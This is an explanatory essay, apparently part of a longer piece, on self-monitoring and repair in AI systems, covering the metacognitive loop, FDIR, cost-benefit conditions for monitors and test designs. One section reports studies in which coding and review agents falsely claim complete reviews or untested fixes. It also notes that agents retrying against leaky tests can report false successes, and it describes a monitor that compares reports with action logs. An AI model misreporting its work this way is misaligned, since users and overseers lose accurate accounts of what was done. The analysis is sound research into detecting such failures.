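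Repeated attempts at a repair tend to become less useful. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models this for programs written by language models. The effectiveness of a repair attempt starts at E₀ and falls at a rate λ:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

An agent's chance of repairing its work decays exponentially with each attempt, halving every ln 2/λ attempts (about 0.69/λ), where λ is the decay rate. Suppose the first repair has a 40 per cent chance of success and the half-life is two attempts. The chances for the first five repairs are then about 40, 28, 20, 14 and 10 per cent. If each attempt costs a tenth of what a successful repair is worth, the fifth only breaks even, and the agent should stop after the fourth or try a different approach.

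An imperfect test is another reason to limit retries. If the test passes 5 per cent of wrong solutions, an agent that cannot solve the problem has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The agent would then stop and report success. A second set of tests, with results hidden from the agent during its attempts, would catch many of these false successes.

The designer can set the limit in advance, as with the finite lists of responses in the Maryland group's monitor. When the agent reaches the limit, it should report what it tried and what still fails, so that the next person or agent doesn't start with repairs that have already failed.

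### Reports of repairs that did not happen

An agent's final message is often the only part of its work that a user reads, and it can be wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. They checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

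In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 per cent, the agent failed to review at least one file. It disclosed this in 152 of those runs, claimed a complete review in 409, and did not mention the gap in the other 213. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' reports from real programming work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

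In one example, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described but had not tested whether it solved the problem.

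A monitor can look for such cases by comparing the report with the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both, along with instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed false claims and false alarms, about 13 points more than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The monitor is still a language model, but it has outside evidence from the recorded commands and their results.

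When an agent claims to have repaired something, the log should show that it repeated the failed action after its last change and that the action then succeeded. In the database example, the agent would have had to restart the server and check for the missing tables. If the log contains no such test, the monitor can run one before passing the report to the user.

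## Judging whether self-monitoring makes a system robust

A monitor makes its host more robust if it prevents more loss than it causes. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues stated this as a condition that researchers can check for one monitor on one host. Their larger claim, that a single monitor could serve many hosts, needs a different kind of evidence.

### When a monitor pays for itself

Let D be the number of real perturbations the monitor detects in some period, and F the number of false alarms it raises. V is the average value of its response to a real perturbation, and I is the average cost of its response to a false alarm. The monitor improves performance when

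D × V > F × I

V and I are both areas on a graph of performance over time. V is the area between the host's performance with the monitor's response and its estimated performance without it. I is the area lost when the monitor disturbs a host that was working properly.

In an invented example, a learner normally earns 3 units of reward per turn. A perturbation cuts this to 1, and it then climbs steadily back to 3. Without a monitor, the recovery takes 2,000 turns, so the learner loses 2 × 2,000 / 2 = 2,000 units. With a monitor, the learner discards its policy at once and recovers in 500 turns, losing 500 units, so V is 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. A false alarm makes an unperturbed learner discard its policy and lose the same 500 units, so I is 500.

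The table compares three settings of the detector over a period with ten perturbations.

| Detector | Detections (D) | False alarms (F) | D × V | F × I | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 5 | 9,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 |
| Medium | 8 | 12 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Sensitive | 9 | 30 | 13,500 | 15,000 | −1,500 |

The sensitive detector catches nine of the ten perturbations but still leaves the learner worse off than having no monitor. The medium detector satisfies the condition, but the strict one does better. Moving from strict to medium adds two detections, which gain 3,000 units, and seven false alarms, which lose 3,500. A designer choosing among thresholds that satisfy the condition therefore still has to compare the gain from extra detections with the loss from extra false alarms.

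A detector can also help in one environment but not in another. False alarms occur between perturbations, so their number depends mostly on the length of the period, whereas D depends on how often conditions change. With five perturbations instead of ten and the same detection rates, the strict detector's gain falls to 2,000 units and the medium detector's falls to zero. It therefore makes sense to ask, as Anderson and Oates do, which combinations of monitor, monitored component, surrounding system and environment produce a benefit.

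V can fall as the detector becomes more sensitive, because many of the additional perturbations it catches will be small. A learner that discards its policy after a trivial change loses 500 units, as it does after a false alarm. If a third of the detected perturbations were trivial, V would drop from 1,500 to about 833, and the strict detector's gain from 6,500 to 2,500.

The condition leaves out missed perturbations. Omitting them is reasonable if the two hosts being compared differ only in the monitor, because a monitor that misses a change leaves its host no worse off than a host without one. But a designer may install a monitor and then switch off the host's continuous learning, since the monitor is supposed to detect trouble. Each miss can then do more harm than before, and a fair calculation has to include that harm.

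### Including the cost of the monitor

A monitor also uses time, memory and processing power. As Anderson and colleagues observe, even a correct decision to do nothing wastes resources compared with a system that would have done nothing anyway. Their full formula for the value of a monitored system is

(P − F × I + D × V) × (Q / R)

P is the host's total performance without the monitor, R is the amount of resources the system needs, and Q is the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resource.

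Anderson and colleagues illustrate the role of Q with two systems. The first produces one unit of performance from one unit of resource, and the second produces two from ten. Measured by performance per unit of resource, the first is ahead by 5 to 1. They then suppose that a unit of performance is worth $1.00 and a unit of resource costs $0.10. They conclude that the ranking reverses, giving a ratio of 1 to 2.

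Their formula does not produce this result. Q is 1.00 / 0.10 = 10 for both systems, so the first system's value is 10 × 1/1 = 10 and the second's is 10 × 2/10 = 2. The ratio is still 5 to 1, because multiplying both values by the same number does not change their ratio.

Subtracting the cost of the resources gives a different answer:

| System | Value of performance | Cost of resources | Net value |
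|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × $1.00 = $1.00 | 1 × $0.10 = $0.10 | $0.90 |
| Second | 2 × $1.00 = $2.00 | 10 × $0.10 = $1.00 | $1.00 |

The second system is better, as Anderson and colleagues intended, but only by ten cents. Their ratio of 1 to 2 compares only performance, which would be correct if resources were free. If a unit of resource cost more than about 11 cents, the first system would be better.

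Performance per unit of resource is a sensible measure when the owner can run more copies of the cheaper system. Ten copies of the first system would use ten units of resource and have a net value of $9.00. But nine extra controllers are no use to someone with one rover. For a single host, a monitor is worth adding when

extra performance × its price > extra resources × their price

If a unit of reward in the earlier example were worth one cent, the strict detector's gain of 6,500 units would be worth $65, and the monitor's extra computation would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

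The mistake does not affect the simpler condition, D × V > F × I, which omits resources. It also makes little difference to the grid experiment, where Anderson and colleagues report that the monitors needed almost no extra computation. It would matter more for a language-model agent that calls its model a second time to review every answer.

### Changes that slow a host and changes that block it

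The value of detecting a perturbation depends on what the host would have done without help. A learner that keeps exploring usually recovers by itself, while a host with a fixed policy keeps performing poorly until something intervenes. A barrier perturbation stops progress altogether.

The next table extends the example to a period with 10,000 turns left. It assumes that the monitor restarts learning in the fixed-policy host, which then recovers over 500 turns. The blocked host earns nothing for 500 turns before a repair works.

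| Situation | Loss without a monitor | Loss with a monitor | Value of the detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change slows a host that keeps learning | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| A change slows a host with a fixed policy | 20,000 | 500 | 19,500 |
| A change blocks a host completely | 30,000 | 1,500 | 28,500 |

One detection in the last row would make up for 57 false alarms at 500 units each.

The 2006 experiment covered only the first row, because its learners never stopped learning and none of its perturbations were barriers. Anderson and colleagues accept that a monitor can help in such cases but is not necessary, so the gain of about 7 per cent comes from the kind of host that least needs one.

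The gain isn't necessarily larger elsewhere, because false alarms can become more harmful too. If a designer kept the policy fixed because random actions are dangerous, a false alarm that restarts exploration might lose far more than 500 units, and a single accident could cancel the benefit of several correct detections.

Blocked hosts are also the easiest to help with a simple device. Many computers have a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine if its software stops sending a regular signal. A similar time limit on a robot's progress could detect that it was stuck at a fence without any knowledge of sensors, models or types of failure. If a general-purpose monitor does well on barriers, researchers still have to check whether a time limit would do as well.

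### Two kinds of generality

The general claim is that self-monitoring makes a system more robust and saves human work. Anderson, Fults and colleagues (2008), in *A Self-Help Guide For Autonomous Systems*, describe their goal as making artificial systems more robust and less dependent on their designers. If engineers had to rebuild the monitor for every host system, it could make those systems more robust without saving human work.

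Schmill and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor could be general. A domain-general monitor can connect to many kinds of host "out-of-the-box". Each host sends its expectations and readings in an agreed format, along with a list of the actions the monitor may adjust. An anomaly-general monitor has categories broad enough to classify almost any anomaly, so it always has some basis for choosing a response.

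A monitor that accepted data from robots, planners and dialogue programs but detected only missed deadlines would be domain-general without being anomaly-general. If it could classify almost any fault but took months to connect to each new host, it would be anomaly-general but not domain-general.

In 2008, Schmill and colleagues wrote that their "primary scientific hypothesis" was that one general-purpose reasoner could be useful to many hosts, and said they were trying to find out whether and how far this was correct. Two years later, Haidarian and colleagues wrote that preliminary results from their pilot studies demonstrated both kinds of generality.

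The pilot studies suggest that noting, assessing and guiding is a useful pattern for designing different programs, but they don't show that a monitor can be domain-general. Programmers built separate monitors for the grid learner and the train-dialogue program, each with knowledge of its own host. A domain-general monitor would have to work on different hosts without alteration.

The tank game comes closer, because a version that Anderson and colleagues described in 2007 used the three ontologies. The loss of a tank activated a general indication for death, which pointed to either an incorrect model or a plan that used too many resources. The monitor traced the first possibility to an error in the host's procedures and advised the host to amend its controller. The monitor used the general concepts to select a routine, but the routine itself found the remedy by discovering that firing was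 useful.

### Whether failures fall into a few types

According to the argument for anomaly generality, a perturbation can harm a program only by affecting some part of it, such as its sensors, models or procedures. Schmill and colleagues infer that, however many perturbations there are, a program can fail in only a limited number of distinct ways, and that there are usually even fewer ways to cope.

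A single category called "something is wrong" would cover every failure but would not help the monitor choose a repair. The monitor's failure categories therefore have to be narrow enough to rule out some repairs but general enough to apply to host systems their designers have never seen.

One way to measure the benefit of self-monitoring is to count the repair attempts a diagnosis saves. Suppose a host has 12 possible repairs, exactly one of which will work. Trying them in random order takes 6.5 attempts on average. If the monitor divides the repairs into four categories of three, a correct diagnosis reduces the average to 2. An incorrect diagnosis raises it to 8, because the host tries three repairs that fail before searching the other nine.

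If the monitor is right half the time, the average is 5 attempts, so even an unreliable diagnosis can help. At 25 per cent accuracy, the rate expected from random guessing among the four categories, the average returns to 6.5. An experiment could measure this reduction in attempts by comparing the monitor with a version that tries the same repairs in random order.

Anderson and colleagues recognised in 2007 that the ontologies were incomplete. They described the links between them as "very sparse" and said truly general reasoning would need many more. They also left open whether the link strengths would be similar across domains or whether each system would need its own.

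That second question is crucial to the general claim. A reward sensor in a simulated grid may never fail, while a camera on a rover may fail often because of dust. If the monitor uses the same probabilities for both, it will misjudge at least one of them. If engineers or training have to set the probabilities for each host, some of the supposedly general knowledge is specific to the host.

### What designers still have to supply

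Even a domain-general monitor needs a designer to specify what the host should expect and what it can change. Haidarian and colleagues reply that an existing program usually needs few changes, because its designer can extract the expectations and corrections already implicit in it. Someone building a new host can plan for the monitor from the start.

How much work a general monitor saves depends on the alternative. To connect one to a host with 20 expectations and ten corrections, a designer would supply those 30 items, plus costs and some facts about the host. Without a general monitor, the designer might write 20 short lists, each giving the corrections to try when one expectation fails. Writing the lists takes modestly more work, but they can use detailed knowledge of the host.

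It is also unclear which part of the method produces the benefit. Schmill and colleagues observe that adding a metacognitive loop forces engineers to understand their program in a structured way and to make its capabilities explicit. Engineers could get this advantage without the ontologies. A program may become more reliable once its designers write down what every action should achieve, even if it handles violations with ordinary error-handling code.

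Schmill and colleagues conceded that a programmer could have hard-coded the grid-world monitor's choices, and responded with a more complex testbed, the rover. This was reasonable, but published scores for the rover with and without its monitor would have made their response stronger.

### When the monitor is at fault

The monitor is also a program, so it may contain errors, misread its data or take too long. Anderson and Perlis would keep it simple and fast, without clever tricks or deep reasoning. If it gets stuck in its own repairs, they would rely on their limit on time without progress to interrupt it.

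These precautions work better against a monitor that is slow or repetitive than against one that chooses the wrong response. A monitor that lowers an expectation when it should have repaired a sensor may finish quickly and leave no violation to detect. If the monitor crashes, it can't check its own progress, so a separate timer or person has to detect the crash.

Anderson and Perlis describe the monitor as an exceptional module that does not adapt, although almost everything else in the system can. They found the idea of training it intriguing but left that for later work. A fixed monitor is easier to test and predict, but it can be brittle in the same sense as its host, because its designers chose its categories and rules for the problems they had in mind.

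Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how reliable the host already is. If a robot fails on 5 of every 100 missions, a monitor that prevents 80 per cent of those failures but causes 1 per cent of the other missions to fail would reduce the total to about 2 in 100. If the robot failed on only 1 mission in 100, the same monitor would raise the total to about 1.2. The same problem arises when language models review their own answers.

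### Fault detection, isolation and recovery

Engineers had methods for handling faults before the metacognitive loop. One is fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), whose three stages closely resemble the loop's noting, assessing and guiding. A typical version compares a machine's readings with the values a mathematical model predicts. The difference is called a residual. A large residual indicates a fault, and the pattern of residuals helps to isolate the faulty part.

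For a simple water pump with two sensors, the pattern might look like this:

| Fault | Flow reading differs from the model | Pressure reading differs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty flow sensor | Yes | No |
| Faulty pressure sensor | No | Yes |
| Worn pump | Yes | Yes |

If only the flow reading is wrong, the controller can ignore that sensor and estimate the flow from the pressure. If both readings are wrong, it can switch to a spare pump. The general monitor's network would have to distinguish a sensor failure from other causes using much broader concepts, and might need to try a repair before it could do so.

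Haidarian and colleagues think FDIR's detailed models and specific fixes limit its use in other domains. They think their own approach gives the system more freedom to make discoveries, as the tank did when it tested its actions.

This comparison is fair about the effort model-based diagnosis requires. Engineers have to build a good model for each machine, which can take a lot of work and may be impossible for an open-ended conversation. But the reasoning procedure can be general. Engineers can use the same one on a pump and a power supply by giving it a different model, much as the metacognitive loop receives different expectations from each host. The approaches differ mainly in how much the designer has to specify.

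FDIR can also use general responses. Many spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they switch off equipment they don't need, keep their solar panels pointed at the Sun and wait for instructions. This helps with many faults, including some undiagnosed ones. Many spacecraft also carry a command-loss timer, which starts a procedure for restoring contact when no command has arrived for a set time. The timer implements almost exactly the expectation that Anderson and colleagues recommended for their lost satellite.

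A detailed model also lets engineers calculate or simulate how the system will respond to known faults before they deploy it. An open-ended search for a repair is harder to check in advance. FDIR is therefore likely to be the better choice for a well-understood machine that could injure someone. The loop is more useful where a good model is unavailable and the host can safely experiment. A designer could also combine the two approaches, using specific diagnoses for known faults and the general monitor for other anomalies.

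### What the monitor cannot recognise

In 2011, Cox, Oates and Perlis found gaps in the metacognitive loop, such as its weak model of perception, and these gaps also affect the claim that the loop is general. Their criticism is more credible because Oates and Perlis were among the method's main developers.

One limitation concerns the kinds of anomaly a monitor can detect. Cox's program Meta-AQUA recognises three signs of failure:

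- a contradiction, when an outcome differs from what the program expected
- an impasse, when the program tries to form an expectation but cannot
- a surprise, when something happens about which the program had no expectation and had not tried to form one

The metacognitive loop works mainly with contradictions. A time limit can turn an impasse into a contradiction, because failing to produce an answer by the deadline violates an expectation. Surprises are harder to treat as contradictions. If a delivery robot has no expectation about smoke, it can drive through a smoky corridor at its usual speed without violating any expectation. A monitor could miss this event even if its categories for violated expectations were perfectly general.

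Cox and colleagues also point out that neither the loop nor Meta-AQUA had any measure of confidence during a task. Without one, a program cannot judge whether it is getting closer to an answer, so it has difficulty deciding whether to continue, change its approach or ask for help. A record of past experiences would also help here, because a monitor could check how long a previous, similar repair had taken before concluding that the current one had failed.

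The three researchers did not reject the loop, which they continued to describe as a domain-general framework. But their preference for a new architecture fits poorly with the hope that engineers could attach a small monitor to almost any finished program. The monitor would need more information about the host's perception, memory and reasoning than a list of expectations and corrections provides.

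### A fair test of the general claim

A convincing test would use the same unchanged monitor on several hosts. The researchers would first publish its categories, links, probabilities and thresholds. For each host, they could supply only expectations, corrections, costs and basic facts. If they had to adjust anything else to make the monitor work, they would count that host as a failure of domain generality.

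The hosts should differ in more than subject matter. A suitable set might include a dialogue program, a mobile robot, a planner, a reinforcement learner with a fixed policy and a language-model agent. People outside the monitor's development team should choose the hosts, because developers may unintentionally select programs that suit their own categories.

A separate team should choose the faults and keep them secret until the monitor is ready. Some should slow the host and others block it. Several faults should produce the same symptom, so that the monitor has to diagnose the cause. The test also needs changes that improve conditions, faults in two parts at once, and long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

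Each host would run with the same faults in five versions:

| Version | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Host without a monitor | Whether monitoring helps at all |
| Host with a time limit and a restart | Whether it needs more than a very simple monitor |
| Host with the general monitor, trying repairs in random order | Whether the diagnosis adds anything |
| Host with the complete general monitor | How well the proposed method works |
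| Host with a monitor written specially for it | How much performance the general method gives up |

The engineers who write the specialised monitor should receive the same expectations and corrections as the general one. Otherwise, the general monitor might perform better only because its team described the host more carefully. Both teams should also record their hours, because a specialised monitor built with unlimited development time would not be a realistic comparison.

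Total performance over a run is the best main measure, since it includes both the damage from faults and the disruption from unnecessary repairs. An evaluation should also report recovery times, missed faults, incorrect diagnoses, harmful repairs and the resources the monitor used. It should report false alarms separately, for example as the number per 100 hours of normal operation. A detection rate means little without this number, because a monitor can detect every fault by raising an alarm continuously.

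Estimating a low false-alarm rate reliably takes many runs. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 fault-free runs, the results are compatible with a rate of about 1 per cent. Thousands of runs on one robot would measure the rate precisely for that robot but give no evidence about other hosts.

For the general claim, the number of hosts matters more than the number of runs. If a monitor were equally likely to help or harm any new host, it would help all of the first three by chance one time in eight, but all of the first five only one time in 32. Five hosts is therefore a sensible minimum, and the results should appear separately for each, because a large gain on one host could hide losses on the others.

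The general monitor could be useful without outperforming the specialised ones. Suppose that its core takes 1,000 hours to build and connecting it to each host takes another 20, while a specialised monitor takes 200 hours per host. The general monitor would take less time in total for six or more hosts. A company with ten hosts would save 800 hours, which it could weigh against any difference in performance.
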